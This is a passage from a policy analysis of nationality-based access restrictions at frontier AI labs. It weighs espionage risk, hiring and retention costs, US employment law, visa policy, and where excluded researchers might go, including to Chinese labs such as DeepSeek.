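The law also affects who is counted as a spy. An engineer who takes files to an American competitor may face only a lawsuit, and so be left out of espionage figures. The same theft can be economic espionage if it is done for the benefit of a foreign government. This distinction makes sense for national security, but it means that espionage figures cannot show which employees are most likely to steal from their employer, whatever the reason.

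### The Manhattan Project's spies

The wartime atomic bomb project offers a small historical check, because it was extremely secret and employed many immigrants. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with a British team and gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer also passed secrets from Los Alamos, and all three were born in New York. George Koval, a Soviet agent who worked at other project sites, was born in Iowa.

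A citizens-only rule would have stopped Fuchs, who probably did the most damage, but none of the other four. It would also have excluded Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he led the team that started the first nuclear reactor in 1942.

These spies had more in common in their sympathy for communism than in their birthplace. The comparison with China is imperfect because the Soviet Union did not need to threaten Fuchs's family to get his help. Five people are also too few to estimate a rate from.

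### How much risk an exclusion would remove

An invented example shows what a nationality rule can achieve under different assumptions. A lab has 1,000 staff, including 100 PRC nationals. Over five years, each PRC national has a 1 in 500 chance of stealing something important, and each of the other staff has a 1 in 5,000 chance.

The 100 PRC nationals account for 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 expected thefts and the other 900 staff for 900 ÷ 5,000 = 0.18, a total of 0.38. Excluding the PRC nationals, who are a tenth of the staff, would remove about 53 percent of the expected thefts.

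Nearly all of the 100 people excluded would still be innocent, and there is an 82 percent chance that none of them would ever have stolen anything. On average, the lab would have to exclude 500 such people to prevent one theft.

The result depends mainly on how much riskier PRC nationals are than their colleagues. If they are *r* times as likely to steal, excluding them from this lab removes *r* ÷ (*r* + 9) of the expected thefts, because there are nine other employees for each PRC national. The rule removes at least half of the expected thefts only if *r* is at least 9. At Cato's ratio of about six, which compares all immigrants with natives, it would remove about 40 percent.

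| Assumption | Expected thefts without the rule | Thefts the rule prevents | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.38 | 0.20 | 53% |
| PRC nationals are no riskier than others (1 in 5,000) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10% |
| PRC nationals are twice as risky (1 in 2,500) | 0.22 | 0.04 | 18% |
| PRC nationals are 50 times as risky (1 in 100) | 1.18 | 1.00 | 85% |
| 50 of the other staff are naturalized citizens under the same pressure (1 in 500) | 0.47 | 0.20 | 43% |
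| Half of the blocked thefts happen anyway through other employees | 0.38 | 0.10 | 26% |
| The rule excludes 250 other foreign nationals too | 0.38 | 0.25 | 66% |

The row on naturalized citizens reflects what former officials told Harris and Harris about pressure on Americans with relatives in China. The row on blocked thefts accounts for the possibility that an intelligence service will recruit someone else if its first choice loses access.

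The last row covers every nationality, as the June order does, but it also excludes green-card holders. Excluding 350 people instead of 100 prevents only another 0.05 thefts. If the main concern is Chinese espionage, the first 100 exclusions provide most of the security benefit and cause less than half of the disruption.

All these figures leave out hacking by outsiders and careless talk by staff, so the rule would remove a smaller share of a lab's total risk than they indicate. If every risk were ten times higher, the percentages would stay the same, but the rule would prevent ten times as many thefts.

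The damage a theft would do matters just as much. If a theft would do $1 billion of damage, excluding the PRC national in the original example avoids an expected loss of $2 million, which is worthwhile only if losing the person's work costs less. For a British colleague with a 1 in 5,000 risk, the expected loss avoided is $200,000. If a theft would do $100 billion of damage, these figures rise to $200 million and $20 million, and exclusion can look justified even for people who are almost certainly innocent. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the rule, because one expects a theft to shorten the United States' lead by a few months and the other expects it to make the United States lose the whole race.

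## What access restrictions would do to hiring and retention

Whether a nationality rule is worthwhile depends partly on how much work a lab would lose under it. Some of the loss is easy to count, since the rule defines whom it excludes. The rest depends on how other people react, including managers, job candidates and colleagues the rule does not cover. The June order did not last long enough to show these reactions, so the evidence has to come from universities, government laboratories and other employers.

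### How many researchers each rule would exclude

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 350 US-born and 650 foreign-born. Among the foreign-born, 195 are naturalized citizens, 195 hold green cards and 260 hold temporary visas. PRC nationals make up 35 percent of the visa holders. These figures are all assumptions. The foreign-born share is close to that among conference authors, but there are no public data on the legal status of any lab's researchers.

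A citizens-only rule would exclude the 195 green-card holders and the 260 visa holders, or 455 people in total. An export-style rule, based on the term "foreign person", would exclude only the 260 visa holders. A rule for PRC nationals on temporary visas would exclude 35% of the visa holders, or 91 people.

That last rule would not cover PRC nationals with green cards. If they also made up 35 percent of the green-card holders, a rule covering all PRC nationals would exclude another 68 people, for a total of 159.

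| Assumption changed | Citizens-only rule | Export-style rule | Rule for PRC visa holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 455 | 260 | 91 |
| 500 researchers are foreign-born, with the same mix of statuses | 350 | 200 | 70 |
| 325 are naturalized and 130 hold visas | 325 | 130 | About 46 |
| 65 are naturalized and 390 hold visas | 585 | 390 | About 137 |
| PRC nationals are 15% of visa holders | 455 | 260 | 39 |
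| PRC nationals are 50% of visa holders | 455 | 260 | 130 |

These totals assume that the rules cover something every researcher needs, such as the lab's training methods. If the rules covered only the raw weights, and only 100 of the 1,000 researchers needed access to them, the three rules would exclude about 46, 26 and 9 people, assuming that group has the same mix of statuses, and everyone else could keep working as before.

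Headcount is also a poor measure of how hard people are to replace. Losing nine people could set a lab back further than losing 91 if the nine include the only two who understand why training runs keep failing.

### Licenses, split teams and cautious managers

An export-style rule would normally let the lab apply for licenses. If all 260 visa holders waited the full 90 days that the government can normally take, and half of their work involved the controlled technology, the lab would lose about 32 person-years of research (260 × 90 × 0.5 ÷ 365), or roughly 3 percent of a year's work. If it then hired 60 visa holders a year, it would lose about 7 person-years each year to the same wait.

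The delay alone is therefore a moderate setback if the government grants the licenses. If it refused them to PRC nationals, 91 people at the lab would lose access for as long as they remained on visas.

Splitting teams by status could be more disruptive. If the lab works in teams of eight and assigns people without regard to status, the chance that a team has no visa holders is 0.74⁸, or about 9 percent, so an export-style rule would affect 91 percent of teams. Even the rule for PRC visa holders, which excludes 9 percent of researchers, would affect just over half of teams. Each affected team would have to keep someone out of certain meetings, code reviews and documents, or reorganize by immigration status instead of skill. The real share of affected teams would be lower if researchers from the same country tend to work together.

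A manager who expects these problems may start to prefer citizens, even for jobs the rule does not cover. This effect is hard to measure because rejected candidates rarely learn why they were rejected. A manager might also start to prefer citizens before any rule exists. After June 2026, anyone hiring for a two-year project had to consider that another order could end a foreign researcher's access in one evening.

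### How AI companies recruit immigrant researchers

Access rules could also disrupt recruitment at an earlier stage. In *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, Fry and Glennon (2025) traced the careers of 1,757 people who earned AI doctorates at 20 top US universities between 2014 and 2018. They counted graduates with foreign undergraduate degrees, just over half of the sample, as immigrants. Many of these immigrants came from India, China and other low- and middle-income Asian countries, and 51 percent of that group took their first job at a leading technology or AI employer, compared with 38 percent of other immigrants and 26 percent of graduates with American undergraduate degrees. Weighted by group size, these shares imply that about two-thirds of the graduates who joined those employers were immigrants.

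Among graduates who joined leading employers, 61 percent of the Asian group had done an internship first, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. Graduates from the Asian group were about 22 percentage points more likely than Americans to have done an industry internship during their doctorate, after controlling for earlier publications, work experience, university, department and graduation year.

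Fry and Glennon suggest that internships help companies judge candidates whose foreign degrees and references are hard to interpret. In their survey, 27 percent of students from the Asian group said an advisor had directly helped them get an internship, compared with 5 percent of Americans. Only 14 percent of the graduates they contacted completed the survey, so these figures are less reliable than the career data.

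A licensing rule would be particularly awkward for interns. A summer internship lasts about three months, so an intern who needed a license could spend all of it waiting. A lab could apply for licenses months ahead. It could also have interns work on openly published models, but it would then learn less about how well they would do the actual job.

The study can't show how many researchers a lab would lose this way. It finds correlations, and people who already want an industry career are more likely to seek internships. The list of leading employers includes Google, Facebook and Nvidia, but also Disney and Wells Fargo. The graduates also entered the job market before the current AI boom, when frontier labs employed far fewer people than they do now.

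### Chinese-origin scientists after the China Initiative

The best evidence on how people react to suspicion comes from the Justice Department's China Initiative. According to Physics World, the department brought more than 20 court cases against scientists of Chinese descent, and most ended in acquittals or hung juries. One defendant, the MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, was a US citizen, so a citizenship rule would not have excluded him. His research group dispersed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later.

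*Reverse Brain Drain?*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, summarizes a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent that Yu Xie and colleagues conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had considered leaving the United States. Yet 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and the survey has no earlier round for comparison.

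Far fewer scientists leave than consider leaving. Xie and colleagues also used publication records to identify scientists with Chinese surnames who started their careers in the United States and later moved to institutions abroad. Annual departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and SCCEI reports a 75 percent increase after the initiative began.

Part of the long-term rise in departures, which averaged about 10 percent a year between 2010 and 2021, may reflect a growing population. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) finds that the number of US computer science professors of Chinese descent in a sample of 1,078 also grew by around 10 percent a year from 2000. About half of them had joined US universities after 2018, so recruitment continued despite the tensions. However, the sample includes only professors who were still in the country, so it does not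 measure how many had left. A 75 percent increase in a few years also seems too fast for population growth alone to explain.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had repeatedly published with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 matched scientists whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries. Until 2019, the two groups were equally likely to keep publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators were still active, compared with 95 percent of the others.

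Scientists of Asian descent made up 56 percent of the group with Chinese collaborators but 64 percent of those who stopped publishing. Attrition was also concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing. But Li and colleagues counted anyone who published nothing for three years as lost, even if that person was still in the country. A computer scientist who joined a secretive AI lab would look the same in their data as one who had given up research.

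Some effects appear among researchers who stay. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Jia, Roberts and colleagues examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, into undisclosed foreign support. They compared 35,140 senior life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had collaborated only with people in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group published about 2 percent fewer biomedical papers than expected, but citations to their papers fell by about 10 percent. The decline started before the pandemic and was no larger at universities with publicly known investigations.

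Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the work had become weaker or other scientists had become reluctant to cite it. They found suggestive evidence that more of the affected scientists moved abroad, though few did. Several of the 12 scientists they interviewed said they had changed research topics or avoided new projects with colleagues in China. Researchers at a frontier lab might similarly stop asking for access to sensitive projects if they expected extra questions.

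These studies support a wide range of estimates for how many people a lab might lose. Suppose the hypothetical lab also employs 200 researchers of Chinese descent whom its rule does not cover. If their attrition rose by three percentage points, as in Li and colleagues' study, six more would leave. If the same share considered leaving as in the survey, and all of them left, the lab would lose 122. The lower figure is more credible because it is based on observed departures, but it comes from academics responding to a different policy.

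An access rule could frighten researchers less than the China Initiative did. Of the 445 survey respondents who planned to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. At a lab, the employer's lawyers would normally handle the license application, and staff would know in advance what they could see. But a rule against PRC nationals would openly single out a nationality. Physics World reports that the Justice Department ended the China Initiative citing a perception that it unfairly questioned the loyalty of people with Chinese roots.

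### Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic

Evidence from inside the labs is mostly anecdotal. The best-documented case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and resigned in September 2025. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's statements about China, including one that called it an "adversarial nation". He wrote that most of the other 60 percent involved internal information he could not share. He also did not want his knowledge of the field to come from a single lab.

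Nobody had restricted Yao's access because of his nationality, so his account suggests that a company's public statements alone can contribute to someone's decision to leave. It cannot show whether he would have stayed without them. He also believed that most of his colleagues disagreed with the statements, so others may have been uncomfortable but stayed.

Hiring data show no general exodus. In 2025 Anthropic gained 22 researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to data company Zeki's figures, reported in Fortune (2026). The figures do not break staff down by nationality, so they could hide losses among Chinese researchers.

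Yao moved to Google DeepMind, so an American company still benefited from his work. Moves between competitors are common. Of the people in these roles who left DeepMind in the year before Fortune's August article, 60 percent went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. If the government restricted only one lab, many of that lab's excluded researchers could probably find similar work at an American rival. A rule for the whole industry would remove that option and make jobs abroad more attractive.

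### National laboratories

The Energy Department's national laboratories are a useful comparison because they combine secret weapons work with open research. They have not excluded Chinese nationals altogether. In a June 2026 letter, senators complained to Energy Secretary Chris Wright that Chinese nationals had made about 1,900 short-term visits in fiscal 2025 (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). The figure does not show how many of the visitors worked on anything sensitive.

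The Department of Energy's order on foreign visitors and staff, *DOE O 142.3C* (2026), took its current form in March. It ties the level of control to what a person can access, exempting certain low-risk situations such as public events and deliveries under full escort.

A House proposal would have barred Chinese and Russian citizens from the nonpublic areas of the Energy Department's security laboratories, according to FYI, AIP's science policy news service. The Biden administration objected that this would make it harder to work with experts from those countries on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Congress later adopted a ban for the nuclear weapons laboratories that allows waivers and also covers citizens of Iran and North Korea.

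In January 2026, according to MeriTalk, Senator Tom Cotton and 11 other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright to stop Chinese nationals from accessing work under the Genesis Mission, a federal project to build an AI and supercomputing platform for science.

No study appears to have measured how these limits affect recruitment. Weapons laboratories can separate people in ways that would be difficult at a frontier AI lab. They have fenced areas and separate classified networks, and a chemist working on batteries has little need for either. Researchers at an AI company often work on the same model and share much of its code.

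### Why rocket companies can recruit under similar rules

Some American companies hire well under nationality restrictions. According to a Justice Department complaint, SpaceX hired more than 10,000 people between 2018 and 2022 while telling applicants that export law required them to be citizens or green-card holders. The company still built the world's busiest rocket launch business. In surveys, American engineering students have regularly ranked SpaceX and Lockheed Martin, a large defense contractor, among the employers they most want to work for.

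This is good evidence that a company can attract excellent staff despite restrictions. Interesting work, high status and a sense of mission can outweigh the inconvenience. Frontier labs offer all of these and usually pay more.

Aerospace companies recruit from a different labor pool than AI labs do. Many of their engineers need only a bachelor's or master's degree, and roughly nine in ten US bachelor's degrees in engineering go to citizens and permanent residents. AI research jobs more often require a doctorate. Fry and Glennon cite figures showing that temporary visa holders earned 39 percent of all US science and engineering doctorates in 2023, and the non-citizen share is higher in fields relevant to AI.

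SpaceX built its workforce while arms export rules were already in force, so candidates who could not work there never joined. Every American rocket company is subject to the same law, so an engineer cannot avoid it by moving to a competitor. The hypothetical AI lab would apply an export-style rule to 260 researchers it already employs, some of whom designed the systems they could no longer use.

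A frontier lab could probably adapt over ten years by training more citizens and sponsoring more green cards. The success of aerospace companies is much weaker evidence that a lab could adapt in the few months it takes to develop a new model.

### What employment law lets a lab do by itself

A lab that wanted to imitate SpaceX could not simply hire only citizens. The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) bans most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they recruit, hire or fire. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, asylees and green-card holders, but green-card holders lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Most become eligible five years after getting their green card.

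The INA does not protect temporary visa holders from citizenship-status discrimination, so a lab can decline to sponsor visas without violating this part of the law. Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, would have had no claim at 32, when she was on an H-1B, but would have had one at 35, when she held a green card.

The ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring has an exception for restrictions that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A contractor can therefore reserve a job for citizens if the work needs a security clearance. The exception extends only as far as the requirement. Export law treats green-card holders, refugees and asylees as US persons, so it does not by itself justify refusing to hire them.

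Title VII of the Civil Rights Act separately bars employers from discriminating by national origin in hiring, pay, assignments and other conditions of work. The Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that Title VII does not ban citizenship requirements unless an employer uses them to discriminate by national origin. Title VII has an exception for jobs that a statute or executive order restricts on national security grounds.

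A voluntary rule against PRC nationals would be risky under Title VII because it singles out one country. A lab might argue that it was responding to Chinese intelligence law and would treat an American of Chinese descent like anyone else. A court could still find that the lab was using citizenship as a proxy for national origin, especially if managers also asked Chinese American staff about their families. Visa holders may also have a claim under Section 1981, an older civil rights law that some courts have applied to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

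| Rule a lab adopts without a government requirement | Main legal risk |
|---|---|
| Hire only US citizens | The INA, because the rule excludes protected green-card holders, refugees and asylees |
| Hire no temporary visa holders | The INA generally allows it; possible claims under Section 1981 |
| Hire no PRC nationals, or keep them off certain projects | Title VII |
| Favor temporary visa holders over US workers | The INA |
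| Limit access to people whose jobs require it, whatever their nationality | Low, if managers apply it consistently |

A lab has more legal freedom to restrict access than to restrict hiring, because the INA's ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not cover ordinary work assignments. But if nobody can do a job without the restricted material, denying a green-card holder access to it amounts to refusing them the job. A lab that investigates employees individually must also comply with state laws on background checks.

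#### SpaceX and the cost of excluding too many people

The Justice Department sued SpaceX in August 2023, alleging that between September 2018 and May 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and refused to consider or hire them. SpaceX had wrongly told applicants that export law allowed it to employ only citizens and green-card holders. According to the complaint, it hired one person who had identified himself as an asylee in his application, and did so about four months after learning of the investigation.

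SpaceX disputed the charge and argued that the administrative court due to hear it was unconstitutional. A federal judge in Texas paused the proceedings in November 2023, and the department dropped the case in February 2025. No court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law, so the case set no precedent.

It is still a good example of how a company can apply export rules too broadly. Excluding refugees would have been simpler than checking which documents prove their status, and wrongly disclosing rocket technology carries severe penalties. A frontier lab suddenly ordered to restrict access would face similar incentives.

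#### OpenAI and the cost of favoring visa holders

The Justice Department made the opposite accusation against OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig, alleging that they had favored temporary visa holders over US workers in the PERM process, through which companies sponsor employees for green cards. Employers must first advertise the job and show that they cannot find a qualified US worker. The two companies agreed in August 2026 to pay $3.2 million, according to the department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*.

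The department found that OpenAI had left these jobs off its public careers site, required applicants to mail paper applications and advertised on the radio late at night. The settlement included $1.2 million in civil penalties and a $2 million fund for back pay, which comes to at least $355,000 per position because fewer than ten positions were involved. OpenAI must also advertise such jobs on its website, accept electronic applications and allow the department to monitor its compliance.

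A green card would free a researcher from an export-style access restriction, so a lab under such a rule would want to sponsor its 260 visa holders as quickly as possible. PERM is one of the main routes, but the settlement shows that the lab could not use a sham job search to sponsor them.

### Visa policy is a separate problem

Visa policy determines whether someone can work in the United States, while an access rule determines what they can see at work. Arguments about AI talent often raise both, but changing one would not solve problems caused by the other. Free and instant visas would not have helped the foreign staff the June order affected, and a researcher with full access to a lab's models must still stop working if their work permission expires.

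Anthropic warned investors mainly about visas and recruitment in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its stock market listing, which appeared on October 26. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*, quotes the company's warning that changes in immigration policy "may inhibit our ability to recruit and retain highly qualified employees". Prospectuses list many possible risks, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that hiring had already suffered.

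Rahman reports a second, more unusual warning. Anthropic said its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Neither general visa reform nor an industry-wide security rule would necessarily remove this fear of retaliation against one company.

The best-known visa dispute is over the $100,000 fee that the Trump administration introduced in September 2025 for certain H-1B petitions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, although another judge had earlier upheld it. The administration appealed, and as of late October court orders were still blocking collection. The government has also proposed a $103,265 fee, which could apply on top of the first. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Anthropic and Google, asked the government in September to withdraw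 the proposal.

A frontier lab could easily afford both fees. Paying them for all 219 H-1B approvals Anthropic received over about six years would have cost about $45 million, and the company had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The fees would be a much greater obstacle for small startups, including those that might train people the labs later hire.

Uncertainty may deter researchers more than fees do. One person told Fry and Glennon that he now advises students in India to come to the United States only if they plan to go home afterwards. According to Rahman, the administration has also suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other companies from the PERM program, which could keep some of their foreign staff on temporary visas for longer.

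If a new access rule made an H-1B researcher's job impossible and the lab dismissed them, the researcher would currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The administration has proposed ending that grace period.

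## Where excluded researchers would go

Researchers excluded from frontier work still have skills that other employers want. They could take other work at the same lab, join an American employer with looser rules, move to an allied country, or join a Chinese competitor. How excluding them affects US security depends heavily on which of these they choose.

Suppose Lin, the hypothetical researcher from Chengdu, is 32 and on an H-1B when an export-style rule bars her from her lab's newest model. If she stays and works on older models, the lab keeps part of her labor and China gains nothing. She learns fewer new secrets, but she still has a badge and friends on the restricted team, and she remembers what she already learned.

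If the rule covers only her lab, she could do similar work for an American rival. The country would keep all of her labor, but any risk of pressure through her parents would move with her, perhaps to a startup or university with weaker security. The rule would make her old lab safer but might not make the country safer.

An excluded researcher could work in London or Toronto, either for an American lab's local office or for a foreign company. British or Canadian authorities could help protect her work, but US officials would have less say over her employer's security. She could also move to China later.

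Her old classmate at a Chinese AI company could also offer her a job. If she accepted, the United States would lose her labor and a competitor would gain it, along with the methods she remembers. Trade secret law would still forbid her to reveal them, but an American court would have little power over what she told colleagues in Beijing.

### Chinese researchers who stayed

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracks 100 researchers who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and were working or studying at US institutions in 2019. They were everyone who fit that description in MacroPolo's sample of 675 researchers with papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2019 conference. By late 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

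Forty-one of the 87 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Many had moved from universities into industry since 2019. More than half of those at companies worked for the seven largest technology firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Three of the 87 had founded American startups.

The group is so small that sampling error alone could put the true share who stayed anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. Chinese researchers faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and the China Initiative in those years, yet they stayed at about the same rate as earlier generations of Chinese doctoral students, roughly 90 percent of whom remained long term.

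Past staying rates may be a poor guide to how researchers would respond to a new access rule, however, because nobody had barred these people as a group from the most interesting work in their field. Many presumably stayed for that work, which a rule would take away. China also had far fewer frontier jobs in 2019 than it has now. And the group had six years to get green cards, buy homes and start families, while a rule for visa holders would mostly affect recent arrivals. Some of them might wait for a green card if it would restore their access.

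The ten who went to China were also unusually influential. Two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest Chinese competitors to American ones. So even if only a small share of researchers return, they can matter a great deal to China's AI industry.

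### Recent moves in both directions

The newer Carnegie Endowment study, which covers the 2025 NeurIPS conference, seems to offer mixed evidence. It found that 41 percent of the researchers in its sample worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 percent and 46 percent in 2022. But it also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China.

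The two findings are consistent because the gains and losses seem to compare where people took their first degree with where they work now. In a sample of just over 10,000, 34 percent worked in the United States and 13 percent had American undergraduate degrees, a difference of roughly 2,100 people. Someone who graduated in Beijing and moved to Stanford in 2005 would still count toward the US gain in 2025. The figures reflect decades of migration and could keep showing a gain for years after new arrivals stopped.

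Another much-quoted figure from the study, a ratio of 30 to 1, compares researchers from China who work in the United States with researchers from the United States who work in China. It leaves out Chinese researchers who returned home, who matter most here. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) wrongly describes it as 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States for each one who made the reverse move. In 2022 the ratio was 46 to 1.

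The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57 to 69 percent, but that share counts both returnees and people who never left. IANS adds that recent US visa restrictions and research cuts may not show up in the data yet, because many of these researchers chose where to study or work years earlier.

Most of the other evidence that researchers are returning to China comes from individual cases. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes the computer vision researcher Ling Haibin, though several of the others work outside AI. In 2025, Wu Yonghui left Google to lead foundation research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became Tencent's chief AI scientist. Tencent's Yao is a different person from the Yao Shunyu who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind.

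China's education ministry counted 570,600 students who went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 who came back, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story. These totals are weak evidence about AI researchers because they cover every subject and destination. Most of the students who returned had also left in earlier years.

### Recruitment and exit controls in China

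Chinese authorities have tried to make the move attractive. According to the same summary, Shenzhen offers qualifying entrepreneurs up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), and a Beijing development zone promises housing, offices and capital. Such grants are small by the standards of frontier labs, but they can help someone start a company. One entrepreneur with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard told Bloomberg that investors in China valued his background more than those in Silicon Valley ever would.

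China is also recruiting foreigners. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes generous research grants and a new visa for scientists. A Chinese citizen like Lin needs no visa to go home, so this program matters more for people of other nationalities. An order that covered every foreign person, as the June order did, would also give Chinese recruiters Indian, Canadian and European researchers to approach.

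Beijing has made it harder for AI staff to leave China. Since early 2026, some leading researchers at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. In September the authorities told some executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, according to a Bloomberg report retold by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流*. The restrictions do not ban travel completely, and it is unclear how many families they cover.

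A separate set of Chinese national rules took effect on September 15. Citizens who break technology export rules can face an exit ban if officials think they may endanger China's industrial or technological security, and people who commit offenses abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล*, a Thai account of a Kyodo report, says the rules target technology executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies.

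These controls probably discourage some returns. A researcher who might have tried a year in Beijing must now consider that the authorities could keep them there, and even visiting parents carries some risk. Many Chinese researchers also told Metz and Tan that they worry US officials will not let them back in. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg expects the Chinese restrictions to force ambitious people to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. An American access rule would make leaving less attractive for those who have yet to choose.

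### How much DeepSeek relied on US training

How much a Chinese lab would gain from returning researchers depends partly on how well it does without them. DeepSeek, which surprised American companies with its R1 model in January 2025, is the best-studied example. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart traced the careers of people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, they extended the work to 356 people who wrote seven papers.

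The update found career information for 271 authors. Of these, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their entire careers at Chinese institutions, and only 80 (about 30 percent) had ever had an American affiliation. In the original study, 63 percent of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the country.

A leading Chinese lab can therefore recruit mostly at home. This weakens both the claim that keeping PRC nationals out of American labs would cripple China's AI research and the claim that China's progress depends on Americans driving researchers away.

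The authors with US experience may still have contributed out of proportion to their numbers. They were the most-cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, although a few famous papers can greatly raise an average. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers in China. Up to 21 had some experience abroad, depending on how many histories are unknown.

Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group, 10 percent went to China. The gap arises largely because the studies started with different groups. A list of DeepSeek authors includes many people who chose to work in China and omits the thousands who stayed in California. For the same reason, the finding that longer stays in the United States did not make DeepSeek's authors more likely to remain there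 is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general. It also rests on only 13 people who had stayed for five years or more.

### Jobs that moved abroad after visa limits

Studies of migration show where people went, but rarely what caused the move. In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020), Britta Glennon, who also coauthored the study of AI internships, isolated the effect of a cut in the H-1B cap. She linked H-1B records to data on American multinational companies and their foreign affiliates. The annual cap on new H-1Bs for most employers fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal 2004, which hurt some companies much more than others.

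Employment at foreign affiliates grew 27 percent more at the affected companies than at the comparison group, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Restricting Immigration Leads US Employers to Move Jobs Elsewhere*. The companies expanded existing offices and opened new ones, mainly in China, India and Canada, and the effect was largest for research jobs. Glennon later estimated that the average multinational hired about 40 employees abroad for every 100 visa rejections. The most international companies were the most likely to hire abroad in response.

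This is strong evidence that limits on foreign workers can push research abroad instead of reserving it for Americans. But the study counts jobs, so the person hired in Toronto may not be the person who was refused a visa. It also predates frontier labs, whose largest training clusters and most experienced teams are harder to move than an ordinary software office.

A visa rejection and an access rule both stop a company from using a particular person in a particular job. After a visa rejection, the company can usually have the same engineer do the same work from Vancouver. Under an access rule based on export law, sharing the technology in Vancouver may also need a license, and for a PRC national it can count as a transfer to China. The June order covered every destination in the world, so moving the work to a foreign office would not have avoided it. But an access rule lets the researcher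 stay in the United States and do something else, which a visa rejection does not.

An access rule might therefore cause fewer researchers to leave than a visa shock would, but a larger share of those who left might go to foreign competitors rather than to an American company's own offices. No study appears to have tested this.

Other countries would welcome some of the excluded researchers. Kraus notes that Britain has set up a £54 million fund to attract leading researchers. In *Protecting America’s S&T Ecosystem*, Donovan (2026), a former White House research security official, mentions Kai Chen, a ChatGPT developer who moved to Canada after the US government denied her a green card.

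Work done in an allied country can still benefit China. One example, according to Donovan, is Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish electrical engineer who went home from the United States because the government gave too little support to long-term theoretical research. He later invented a coding method used in 5G networks, and the Chinese company Huawei built on it with great success. But Arıkan had published his method, so Huawei could have used it wherever he lived. Frontier labs keep their best methods secret, so a researcher's location and employer matter more.

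### Qian Xuesen

Donovan's most famous example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance because it suspected him of communist sympathies. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and kept him in the country for about five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955 and went on to lead China's missile and space programs.

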